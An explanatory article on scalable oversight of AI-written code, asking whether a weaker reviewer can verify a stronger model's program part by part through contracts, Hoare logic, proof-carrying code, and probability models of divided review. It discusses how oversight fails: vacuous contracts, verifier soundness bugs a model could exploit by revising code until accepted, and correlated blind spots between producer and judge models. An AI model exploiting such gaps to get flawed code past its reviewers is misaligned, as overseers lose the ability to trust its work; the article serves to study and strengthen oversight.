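# Scalable oversight of decomposed code: can a weaker reviewer verify a stronger model's work part by part?

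## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Scalable oversight of code is the problem of deciding whether to accept a program written by an AI model that can write more code, and more difficult code, than its reviewer can follow. One proposed remedy, taken from ordinary software engineering, is to split the program into parts, write down what each part must do, check the parts one at a time, and infer that the whole is sound. The remedy depends on that last inference, which holds only under some conditions.

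The producer is the stronger model that writes the code, and the reviewer is the less capable person or model that must accept or reject it.

### The volume of model-written code

Most figures on how much code models write come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged (added to its shared codebase) as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The count covers merged lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect similar statements from OpenAI and Google, and put the share at 75% or more of new code for all three companies. Outside the AI laboratories the share was recently much lower. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% at Microsoft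 from April 2025. But the share can climb quickly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one mid-sized software company for 28 months, and by April 2026 about 90% of its pull requests (changes submitted for review) carried the company's label for AI authorship. These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because lines and pull requests are different units.

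Human code review has not kept pace with code production. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer. Anthropic also describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of model-written code threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before models write code that experts could not understand. Dividing a program helps with volume because several reviewers can share the reading, or one reviewer can recheck only the part that changed. It helps with difficulty only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and some programs are hard to understand because of how their simple parts interact.

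Some developers have responded by no longer reading the code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who judge code by watching what it does when it runs. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that a second, independent AI agent do the reviewing, with people stepping in only when the agent flags uncertainty or the change is risky enough. Somebody still has to know whether the reviewing agent is good enough. The idea of dividing the work is older than either paper. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, describes the research programme of the non-profit Ought, which aimed to break hard reasoning into many small and "mostly independent" tasks for workers who never see the big picture. It is doubtful whether code can be divided into tasks that are this independent.

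### Three ways for a reviewer to be weaker

Dario Amodei and colleagues used the phrase "scalable oversight" in 2016 for the problem of training an AI model when human supervision is limited. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus on supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's in-house review tool, applies the idea to programming, where people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as models' ability to produce it.

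If nobody can judge the model's work, nobody can tell whether a method of oversight succeeded. Bowman and colleagues avoid this problem with a design called sandwiching, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result only at the end. In a simpler version, an answer key replaces the experts. For code, the answer key can be a hidden set of tests or a record of deliberately planted bugs.

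In their own small trial, two groups of five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions per task while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. The researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too well to count as a weak overseer. On one task, the excluded person scored 89% unaided, compared with 49% for the other four. The trial did not involve code, but its choice of tasks is still relevant because each task made people weaker in a different way.

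One task used exam questions from specialised fields, where the participants lacked skill, and more time alone would not have given them the missing knowledge. The other used short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but allowed five minutes per question. Those participants could have answered well with more time.

A code reviewer can also be weak because it lacks context. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's review model does better with access to tools and the whole repository (the project's full store of code), but that some context is always missing, such as what the developer intended or the environment where the program will run. Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time may have to guess what a number in the code stands for. A reviewer can have this weakness without being a less capable model than the one that wrote the code. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's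 code generator and code reviewer are part of the same model.

Dividing the code into parts should help most with a reviewer's lack of time, because each judgement takes less reading. It may also help with a lack of skill. But it can easily make a lack of context worse, because a reviewer who looks at one part sees less of the rest.

### Units, interfaces and contracts

A unit is any part of a program that somebody writes or checks separately, such as a function, a module or a patch. Its interface is what it exposes to other units: names, types of values, and the way to call it.

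Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed among the expected benefits of modular programming that a person could study a system one module at a time. He then showed that this depends on how the system is divided. His example was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line, and prints the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design had separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting, and printing. All of them relied on the exact layout of the lines in memory, so changing that layout meant changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, a single module stored the lines and the others obtained characters from it through function calls, so only that module had to change. Under this criterion, which he called information hiding, each module contains a design decision that no other module depends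 on, and its interface reveals as little as possible of its inner workings.

Parnas wrote that a reader of the conventional version had to know something of the sorting, rotating and reading modules to follow the printing module, and that the system had to be understood as a whole. He offered only a "subjective judgment" that his own version avoided this problem. He also pointed out that the two versions might be identical once assembled into a running program. Tests of the finished program therefore cannot show whether its parts make sense on their own.

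An interface in Parnas's better version consists mainly of function names and the number and types of their parameters, which is enough to call a unit but not to judge it. A reviewer also needs a specification, a statement in ordinary language or logic of what the code should do. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, treated a specification as a contract between the caller and the unit, and compared a call to hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours, but owes nothing if the parcel is too heavy. In code, the precondition is what the caller must ensure, and the postcondition is what the unit then guarantees. The bug is in the caller if the precondition fails, and in the unit if the precondition holds but the postcondition fails.

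Contracts are attractive for review because they assign blame this way. Someone checking a unit can assume its precondition holds, and someone checking the caller can assume the unit's postcondition holds, so neither has to read the code the other is checking. How much reading this saves depends on what the contract contains. Meyer notes that omitting a postcondition is equivalent to writing "True", which every program state satisfies, so no code can violate it. A contract is vacuous if it is so weak that wrong code satisfies it.

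Contracts can also be incomplete on the caller's side. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a caller who meets the obligations listed in a fully spelled-out contract owes nothing else. Programmers can break that rule without noticing when a unit relies on something nobody wrote down. Meyer knew that good parts were not enough. In a textbook passage that Venners raised with him in the interview *Design by Contract*, he wrote that an explicit contract for every interaction between two elements matters most in a system of any size.

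### Catch and over-rejection

Two numbers measure how well a reviewer judges code. Catch is the share of defective code that the reviewer rejects, and over-rejection is the share of correct code it rejects.

Neither catch nor over-rejection means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on both, one who accepts everything scores 0% on both, and one who rejects three changes in ten at random scores 30% on both, on average. The reviewer's decisions carry information about the code only when catch is higher than over-rejection.

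Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and that a reviewer has a catch of 80% and an over-rejection of 10%. The reviewer rejects 40 of the defective changes and lets 10 through, but also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones. Fewer than a third of these 135 rejections are right. If half of the 1,000 changes were defective and the two rates stayed the same, 400 of 450 rejections would be right. The proportion of rejections that are right, which engineers call precision, therefore depends on how many of the changes are defective. Catch and over-rejection do not depend on that number in this way, so they are easier to apply to other settings.

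A reviewer can raise catch at the expense of over-rejection, or the reverse, without getting any better at telling good code from bad. Trębacz describes this trade-off with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. It found more of the real issues in a change, but with much lower precision, when told to report every possible issue, and fewer with higher precision when told to report only serious bugs. So if catch rises after researchers divide a program into parts, they need to check over-rejection to see whether the division improved the reviewer's judgement or only made the reviewer more likely to reject code.

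### A program with two faults

A shop's checkout program has three functions. `parse_price` turns the text of a price into a number, `discount` reduces it, and `charge` bills the customer for the result.

| Function | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `parse_price(text)` | none | returns a whole number p, with p ≥ 0 |
| `discount(p, percent)` | p ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ percent ≤ 100 | returns d, with 0 ≤ d ≤ p |
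| `charge(d)` | d > 0 | bills the customer for d |

Suppose that three reviewers check one function each, and that each function really does meet its contract. The program still has two faults.

A 100% discount code reduces the price to d = 0. That result satisfies the contract of `discount` but violates the precondition of `charge`. Under Meyer's rule, the bug is in the code that calls `charge` without first checking for zero. A reviewer could find this bug without reading the code of any of the three functions, by comparing two lines of the table and seeing that d ≥ 0 does not guarantee d > 0.

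The other fault is a mismatch in money units. `parse_price` returns cents, so an item priced at 12.50 becomes 1250, but `charge` treats the number it receives as dollars. With no discount, the customer pays 1,250 dollars. The types match and every condition in the table holds, since 1250 is a whole number, is above zero and is no greater than the price before the discount step. The requirement that the amount be in dollars is a hidden clause in Meyer's sense, an obligation on the caller that appears in no contract, so a reviewer who compares the contracts line by line will find nothing wrong.

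Both are integration failures, faults that appear only when somebody combines units that each pass their own checks. Comparing the contracts reveals the first fault but not the second, because the contracts omit the currency unit. Such a comparison finds only mismatches in properties that somebody thought to include. The contracts in the table can also miss an error within a single unit. A version of `discount` that ignored the percentage and always returned the full price p would meet its contract, because p lies between 0 and p. The contract is vacuous for that error, so the function would pass however carefully the reviewer checked it against the contract.

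Tests or a mathematical proof can help show that code meets a contract, and proof rules exist for combining contracts. Only the shop can say what it wanted from a discount or which currency unit it meant. A part-by-part check therefore has to establish that each unit of code meets its contract, that the contracts fit together, and that the combined contracts describe what the user wanted.

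## Theory: what contracts allow a reviewer to conclude from the parts

Logic can determine whether each unit meets its contract and whether the contracts fit together. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea of verifying a program in parts to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing. He proposed that programmers write down assertions "which can be checked individually" and from which the correctness of the whole program "easily follows". Later theory established the conditions under which the whole program is correct if its parts are.

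### Hoare triples and the rule for calls

Tony Hoare gave the idea its standard form in 1969. A Hoare triple, written {P} code {Q}, means that if the precondition P is true when the code starts, the postcondition Q is true when it finishes. Together, P and Q form the contract that the code should meet.

Proof rules build larger triples from smaller ones. If {P} first {R} and {R} second {Q} both hold, then running the two pieces in order takes P to Q, and the two proofs share only the condition R. Loops need an invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r = x and a quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The equation x = r + y·q is true at the start and after every pass. It is therefore true at the end, when r is also smaller than y, so q and r are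 the quotient and remainder.

This proof is also valid for y = 0, although the program then runs forever. Hoare's original triples cover only the runs that finish, a guarantee known as partial correctness. Total correctness also guarantees that the code finishes. Proving this requires a quantity that shrinks with every pass through the loop and cannot shrink indefinitely. The remainder r is such a quantity if y is above zero. A reviewer who accepts a proof needs to know which of the two guarantees it gives.

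The rule for calls makes it possible to check units separately. Wherever one unit calls another, the verifier (the program that mechanically checks proofs) must establish the called unit's precondition. It may then assume the postcondition without reading that unit's body. A separate proof shows that the body meets the contract.

*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for C programs that runs these as two checks. The first check replaces every call with a stub, a stand-in that may return any result the contract allows, and checks the program's main assertion against the stubs. The second check takes each function's real code, assumes the precondition, and checks the postcondition at the end. If the second check passes, the stub could have returned any result that the real code returns, so whatever is true with the stubs is true with the real code.

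To pass both checks, a contract must be weak enough for the code to meet and strong enough for callers to rely on. CONVER has a language model relax a function's contract when the function fails it, and strengthen the contracts when the main assertion fails. If the program actually violates its main assertion, no set of contracts can pass both checks.

Contracts reduce the work because the verifier no longer has to consider combinations of branches across functions. Suppose a program calls 20 functions in a row and each contains one if-statement. A run can take either branch in each function, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths through the program. With contracts, the verifier examines 2 paths in each function, 40 in all, plus 20 calls. Adding another function would double the number of paths without contracts, but with contracts it would add only two paths and one call. Changes also take less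 work to check, because if a function's body changes but its contract stays the same, only that function needs a new proof. Dividing the program does not help when a single function is too complex for the checker, and Pirzada and colleagues note that some are.

### The checkout program under the call rule

The shop's checkout program from the previous section consists of three calls:

```
p = parse_price(text)
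d = discount(p, percent)
charge(d)
```

Suppose that the program's own precondition is 0 ≤ percent ≤ 100. The verifier goes through the calls in order.

| Call | What the verifier must prove | What it may assume afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `parse_price(text)` | nothing | p ≥ 0 |
| `discount(p, percent)` | p ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ percent ≤ 100 | 0 ≤ d ≤ p |
| `charge(d)` | d > 0 | the customer has paid d |

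The second proof is easy, since the first call guarantees p ≥ 0 and the program's precondition supplies the rest. For the third, the verifier must show that "d is between 0 and p" implies "d is above 0". That is false when d = 0, and a typical verifier will report a counterexample such as p = 1250, d = 0, so nobody has to think of a 100% discount code to find the fault.

The verifier uses only the contract of `discount`, so it can also reject programs for the wrong reason. If the shop banned free items and 100% codes, the proof would still fail, because the contract allows `discount` to return 0 for any price and percentage. Somebody would have to write a stronger contract, for example that d is p reduced by the given percentage and rounded down to a whole cent. The proof would then fail because of a real bug, since a 50% code reduces a one-cent price to half a cent, which rounds down to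 0. It is simpler to change the program so that it calls `charge` only if d > 0, because the verifier then has to prove only that d > 0 implies d > 0.

The repaired program still treats cents as dollars. No condition in the contracts refers to the currency unit, so the verifier does not check it and accepts the program. If the contracts stated that `parse_price` and `discount` return cents and that `charge` requires dollars, the same rule would expose the mismatch at the third call.

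### Why a weak checker can be enough

Finding an invariant or a proof can take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to let an operating-system kernel run code from an untrusted source. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the producer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys a safety policy published by the kernel's designers. The kernel checks the proof before running the code.

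In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the receiver's safety policy includes a procedure that turns any submitted program into a logical formula, and if the formula is true, the program is safe. The producer computes this formula and proves it, and the receiver recomputes it from the code, so a producer cannot get a program accepted by attaching a valid proof of something else. Changes to the code or the proof usually make the check fail, and a changed program that still passes still obeys the policy. Necula contrasts this with digital signatures, which show who made a program, although even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. The receiver has to trust only a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own policy.

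Necula and Lee tested the scheme on network packet filters, small programs that select data packets, which they wrote by hand in assembly language. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to be done only once. The filters ran faster than filters made safe by other methods because they needed no safety checks while running. But the policy covered only which parts of memory the code could read and write, so a filter that followed it but selected the wrong packets would have passed.

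Generating the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee automated it for their filters, which contained no loops, but they considered full automation impossible in general. Proving what larger programs do has taken a lot of labor. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven person-years for verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel. A strong model might do this work, and checking a proof is equally simple however capable the model that produced it. Benchmarks test how well models write the contracts that the proofs need.

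Certifying algorithms apply the same idea to individual answers. Suppose a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and supplies the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the right-hand side, which is 18, so no common divisor is larger. The checker needs only basic arithmetic and does not have to know how the program found the answer. The certificate covers only that answer, so each new answer needs its own.

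Translation validation compares each output of a compiler with its source, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is right for every program. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) mentions seL4 as an example. Its developers translated the machine code back into a logical form and used automatic solvers to show that it behaves as the C source requires.

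### What the reviewer still has to trust

A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification captures what the user wanted. Vacuous contracts can therefore pass the verifier, and Erfan and colleagues warn that language models can produce them. One of their programming problems asks how many whole numbers x from 0 to L make ax² + bx + c divisible by d. A program that always returns 0 would satisfy a specification that required only a result of at least 0. To catch such cases, Erfan and colleagues also ran the verified programs on test cases from uDebug, a community site for competitive programmers.

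The harm a weak specification can do depends heavily on where it sits in the program. Pirzada and colleagues let a language model write the contracts of the individual functions, and argue that soundness depends only on the checking tool. The main assertion is fixed in advance, so an intermediate contract that is too weak can make the proof fail but cannot make a false assertion pass. In principle, a reviewer could skip the intermediate contracts and read only the specification of the whole program. For the checkout program, that might be "the customer pays the listed price, less the discount, in dollars". The verifier could not prove this from contracts that omit the currency unit, and adding the unit would expose the fault. The checkout program passed earlier because it had no specification for the whole program.

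The reviewer also relies on the verifier and the compiler. Nezamabadi and colleagues report that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both the verifier and the compiler of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. A soundness bug in a verifier can lead it to accept a false claim. Such bugs may matter more when a model keeps revising its code until the verifier accepts it, since a revision can pass because of a bug even if the code is wrong. Nezamabadi and colleagues built replacements for part of Dafny and proved them correct in HOL4, a general-purpose proof checker. This leaves less software to trust, but their system still uses Dafny's unverified front end to read programs. It isn't yet connected to the automatic solvers that make Dafny practical, so they carried out the last step of verification by hand for two small examples.

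Outside libraries add assumptions. If `charge` uses a payment company's library, the verifier may have no source code to check and have to assume the library's contract is true. If the contract is false, every proof that relies on it no longer guarantees that the code is correct. A contradictory contract is worse because anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier would accept any code after the call.

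Some units have no proof. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) use logical rules to combine the contracts of a robot's software modules, but let engineers verify each module by whatever method suits it. They expect that machine-learning components will probably have to rely on tests. A conclusion about the robot then depends on those tests, even though the step from the contracts to the conclusion is proved. As a safety net, Luckcuck and colleagues use the contracts to generate monitors that check for violations while the robot runs.

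### Units that depend on each other

The call rule is a special case of assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits to Amir Pnueli. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes the method's basic claim as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, meaning that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. In the simplest case, one component guarantees P if A holds, and a second guarantees A without assuming anything, so together they guarantee P. This rule does not cover two components that depend on each other.

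Two units, A and B, can both be wrong even if A is right whenever B is and B is right whenever A is. Suppose A and B are programs that should each hold the number 0, and at every clock tick each copies the number the other had. If B holds 0 now, A will hold 0 at the next tick, and vice versa. But if both start with 1, both will hold 1 forever.

Induction over the steps of execution repairs the argument. If both programs start with 0, both hold 0 after one tick, then after two, and so on. In general, the proof for each unit may assume that the other units have met their contracts up to the current step, and must show that the unit meets its own at the next step. If any unit broke its contract, there would be a first step at which this happened. All the units would have met their contracts until then, so the failing unit's proof rules the failure out.

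*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites a 1981 paper by Misra and Chandy for induction over time, and offers an alternative in which the conditions themselves refer to the time. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) applies the induction to two interacting components. If one component can keep its guarantee up to some step, the other's assumptions must be satisfiable for one more step. The first step needs separate treatment because no earlier step supports it.

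Functions that call themselves or each other raise the same problem. Hoare's rule for them permits a proof about a function's body to assume the very contract it is meant to establish. Under partial correctness this is sound, but it can be empty: two functions that only call each other never return, so they meet every postcondition. For total correctness, Dafny requires a measure that gets smaller with each such call and can't fall below zero. Nezamabadi and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard test for verifiers, McCarthy's 91 function:

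```
M(n) = n - 10          if n > 100
M(n) = M(M(n + 11))    if n ≤ 100
```

According to its contract, M returns 91 for every n up to 100, and n − 10 above that. The measure is 111 − n. For n ≤ 100, the inner call has the argument n + 11, which lowers the measure to 100 − n, so the verifier may assume the contract for that call. The inner call therefore returns 91 if n ≤ 89, and n + 1 otherwise. Both results are greater than n and at most 101, so the measure also falls for the outer call. By the contract, the outer call returns 91 for any argument up to 100, and 101 − 10 = 91 for the argument 101. The verifier has covered every input without following any chain of calls to its end.

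In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) search for a separate invariant for each component of a system whose components run side by side. Their main example is a protocol in which a manager and several databases must agree on whether to commit a transaction. Each component's invariant must be true at the start, and every step the component takes must preserve it under the component's assumptions. Together, the local invariants then form an invariant of the whole system. Each one is easier to find than a single invariant that every possible step of the system preserves. Dardik and Kang also applied the method, with some manual work, to a protocol used at the database company MongoDB that existing automatic tools could not handle.

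Induction over steps works for guarantees that nothing bad will happen, but not for guarantees that something good will happen eventually. Suppose a client sends its request once it receives the server's greeting, and the server sends its greeting once it receives a request. Each is guaranteed to send its message if the other does, but both wait forever. The induction fails because neither violates its guarantee at any single step. Someone has to show that one of them will send first.

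### Shared memory and frame conditions

A caller needs to know what a unit leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Hoare's sorting program Quicksort splits a list in two and then calls itself to sort each part. When Foley and Hoare proved it correct in 1971, they specified that each call must leave the elements outside its given part unchanged. If the contract required only that the given part be sorted, the second call could satisfy it and still scramble the part that the first call had sorted.

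The missing clause is a frame condition, which limits what a unit may change. Dafny programmers write it as a "modifies" clause, and the contracts in CONVER include a set of locations that the function may alter. The verifier checks that the body writes nowhere else, so callers can keep everything they knew about the rest of memory. Adding a frame condition to the contract is therefore enough here, as long as somebody can name what the unit may change.

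That becomes difficult when two names can refer to the same piece of memory. If a customer's billing and delivery addresses point to one shared record, a unit that updates the billing address also changes the delivery address. In separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic, contracts describe separate regions of memory. The formula P \* R states that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying P and the other R. The frame rule lets a reviewer infer {P \* R} code {Q \* R} from {P} code {Q} if the code does not assign to any variable that R mentions. The contract must account for all the memory that the unit touches, so the other part stays unchanged. In the address example, the caller could not prove that the two addresses were separate, and the verifier would reject the program. Code with pointers can then be checked one unit at a time again, but the contracts become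 longer.

Units that run at the same time can interfere with each other even if each one is correct by itself. Apt and Olderog give a small example with a shared variable x that starts at 0. One unit adds 1 to x twice and another sets x to 2, so either unit run alone ends with x = 2. If the second unit acts between the first unit's two additions, x goes from 1 to 2 and then to 3.

Hoare's rule of 1972 avoided the problem by requiring that no unit change a variable that another one uses, so the separate proofs could be combined. In the mid-1970s, Susan Owicki and David Gries replaced this restriction with a test for interference, which checks that no assignment in one unit can falsify an assertion in the proof of another. The checker needs the text of every unit, and ten units with 20 assignments and 20 assertions each would need 200 × 180 = 36,000 comparisons. Apt and Olderog point out that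 the method therefore does not derive the correctness of the whole directly from that of the parts.

Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee method of 1981 makes the test part of the contract. Each contract gains a rely condition, which describes the changes by other units that this unit can tolerate, and a guarantee condition, which describes the changes it may make itself. Two units are compatible if each one's guarantee satisfies the other's rely condition. These additions make local checking possible again, although Apt and Olderog warn that in practice this may be as hard as proving freedom from interference. *Using Hoare logic in a process algebra setting* (2019) leaves shared variables out of its rule for parallel programs, because the interference proof would make the logic much less useful. A reviewer who can set conditions for the producer can similarly require code whose units share as little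 changeable memory as possible.

### Deadlock, resource limits and secrets

Programs use locks to stop two units from changing the same data at once, but locks can cause a deadlock. If one unit locks the accounts file and then tries to lock the ledger, while another has locked the ledger and tries to lock the accounts file, neither can continue. Necula and Lee note that a postcondition can require code to release a lock before it returns, but both units might meet that condition whenever they run alone and still deadlock together. Owicki and Gries's method handles deadlock by listing every combination of blocked units and proving each one impossible, which again requires the whole program.

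With a shared convention, a reviewer can do most of this work one unit at a time. If the designers number all the locks and every unit takes locks only in increasing order, units can't end up waiting for each other in a circle, because one of them would have to be waiting for a lock with a lower number than one it already holds. Each contract must then state which locks the unit may take, so that callers can obey the order too. Everyone who writes units has to use the same numbering.

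Contracts need to state limits on time and memory as explicit numbers. A function that takes up to 2 milliseconds may be fast enough, but a caller that uses it 1,000 times needs up to 2 seconds. If the contract states the bound, the verifier can do this multiplication when checking the caller, without reading the function's code. Necula and Lee mention control over resource use as a possible safety policy.

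When units run side by side, their total memory use depends on how much each one needs at the same moment. Ten units that each need up to 200 megabytes may or may not fit into one gigabyte. Giving each unit a fixed allowance of 100 megabytes would let a reviewer check each unit separately, but might rule out programs that work because their units reach their peaks at different times. To accept those programs, somebody has to analyse the whole schedule.

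Even proofs that parallel programs finish have gone wrong. Owicki and Gries proposed proving that each unit's loops finish, and that no other unit increases the quantities meant to shrink as those loops run. In 1990, Apt, Olderog and Frank de Boer found a simple parallel program that passes this test and never stops. The test did not cover some of the assertions on which the separate proofs relied.

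Secrecy is harder to express in a contract because it depends on comparing different runs. A Hoare triple describes one run at a time, whereas a program keeps a secret if changing the secret doesn't change what outsiders can observe. Two units that each keep a secret can still reveal it together. Suppose one unit adds a separate random digit to each digit of a customer's PIN and publishes the last digit of each sum, while another unit publishes the random digits. Neither output alone reveals anything about the PIN, but anyone who sees both can subtract the random digits and recover it.

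Contracts that label data as secret or public can prevent this. If the label "secret" also covers the random digits, the second unit breaks its contract by publishing them, and a reviewer can see that without looking at the first. In ordinary sequential code, if each unit's public outputs depend only on its public inputs, the same is true of the combined program. Units that run at the same time can still leak information through their timing, which these labels usually don't cover.

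Most useful programs also have to reveal a little about secret data on purpose. A function that checks a PIN must return yes or no, and a single result reveals almost nothing. But a caller that tries all 10,000 four-digit PINs will find the right one, even though no single call violates the function's contract. The shop can limit the number of guesses, but the limit works only if it counts attempts from every unit that can call the function.

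## Theory: how errors add up when judgement is divided

A verifier can check a proof mechanically, but most code review consists of judgements by people or models who make mistakes. When several such judgements replace one, the reliability of the result depends on how many there are, how the reviewer combines them, and whether their mistakes tend to occur together.

### Splitting a question until someone can answer it

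The case for dividing judgement comes from research on training AI models. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification for questions too hard for a person to answer or grade alone. The person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the person can take on slightly harder questions in the next round.

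Ought called the general idea factored cognition. *AGISF Week 4* illustrates it with a question about supersymmetry, a topic in theoretical physics. A person who knows no physics can't answer the question in 15 minutes, but might be able to with the help of 100 assistants who each have 15 minutes, or if each of those assistants had 100 assistants of their own. A code reviewer could similarly replace "is this program correct?" with questions about single functions, and split any that were still too hard.

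Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether people can split real tasks. They also warn that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

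*AGISF Week 4* adds some reasons to doubt that dividing judgement works. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who played together online with help from grandmasters. OpenAI had a model summarise books by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries, which may miss the plot. A reviewer who combines 20 verdicts on functions could likewise miss what the program does.

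### False alarms, missed defects and pairs of units

Suppose a reviewer judges each of a program's 20 units and rejects the program if any unit fails. The simplest calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent, so a mistake about one unit does not change the chance of a mistake about another.

If all 20 units are correct and over-rejection is 5% per unit, the chance that all of them pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The reviewer therefore rejects a correct program 64% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require an over-rejection rate of about 0.26% per unit.

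If three units are defective and the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, it catches all three 73% of the time (0.9³) and misses all three 0.1% of the time. The second figure matters if the producer has to rewrite the whole program after any rejection, because one catch is then enough. If the producer repairs only the rejected units, at least one defect survives 27% of the time.

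With a single defective unit among the 20, the reviewer rejects the program 96% of the time, but it also rejects a correct program 64% of the time, so a rejection is only weak evidence of a defect. Precision is also low, since the reviewer rejects on average 0.95 correct units and 0.9 defective ones.

The connections between units need checking too.

| Units | Links if each unit feeds only the next | Possible pairs |
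|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 19 | 190 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 |

If any unit can affect any other, for example through shared memory, a reviewer of 20 units must consider 190 pairs. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct pairs, a correct program would produce 9.5 false alarms on average.

Checking only the links between neighbouring units takes less work, but it can miss faults like the one in the shop's checkout program, where `parse_price` returns cents and `charge` expects dollars. `discount` sits between these two functions and works equally well with cents or dollars, so each link looks fine by itself. A chain of 20 units has 171 pairs that are not neighbours. Parnas's information hiding and the frame conditions in contracts both reduce the number of pairs that can affect each other.

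### Shared blind spots

In practice, errors often occur together. A reviewer who misunderstands a library is likely to misjudge every unit that uses it. In the extreme case, the reviewer makes the same error on every unit or on none. The chance of rejecting the correct 20-unit program then falls from 64% to 5%, and the chance of catching all three defects rises from 73% to 90%. But the chance of missing all three rises from 0.1% to 10%.

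Correlated errors do the most damage when a team relies on votes. In the table below, each reviewer misses 10% of defects, and a defect gets through if a majority of reviewers miss it. In the middle column, the misses are independent. In the right-hand column, all reviewers miss the same 5% of defects and miss the others independently, at a rate that keeps each reviewer's total at 10%.

| Reviewers | Defects that get through, independent misses | Defects that get through, shared blind spot |
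|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

The share of missed defects in the right-hand column never falls below 5%, however many reviewers vote. Asking one model the same question 11 times would probably give results closer to that column than to the middle one.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Their measure therefore counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

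Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this remained true after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

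These results are correlations, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how often one model overlooks another's bugs. They still make it risky to assume that a reviewer from a different company will fail independently of the producer. The risk is probably greater if the same model produces and reviews the code, as Trębacz reports happens at OpenAI.

Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes a vote on their outputs. As Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains, if two of three versions are correct, the system gives the right result. Interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions easy to produce.

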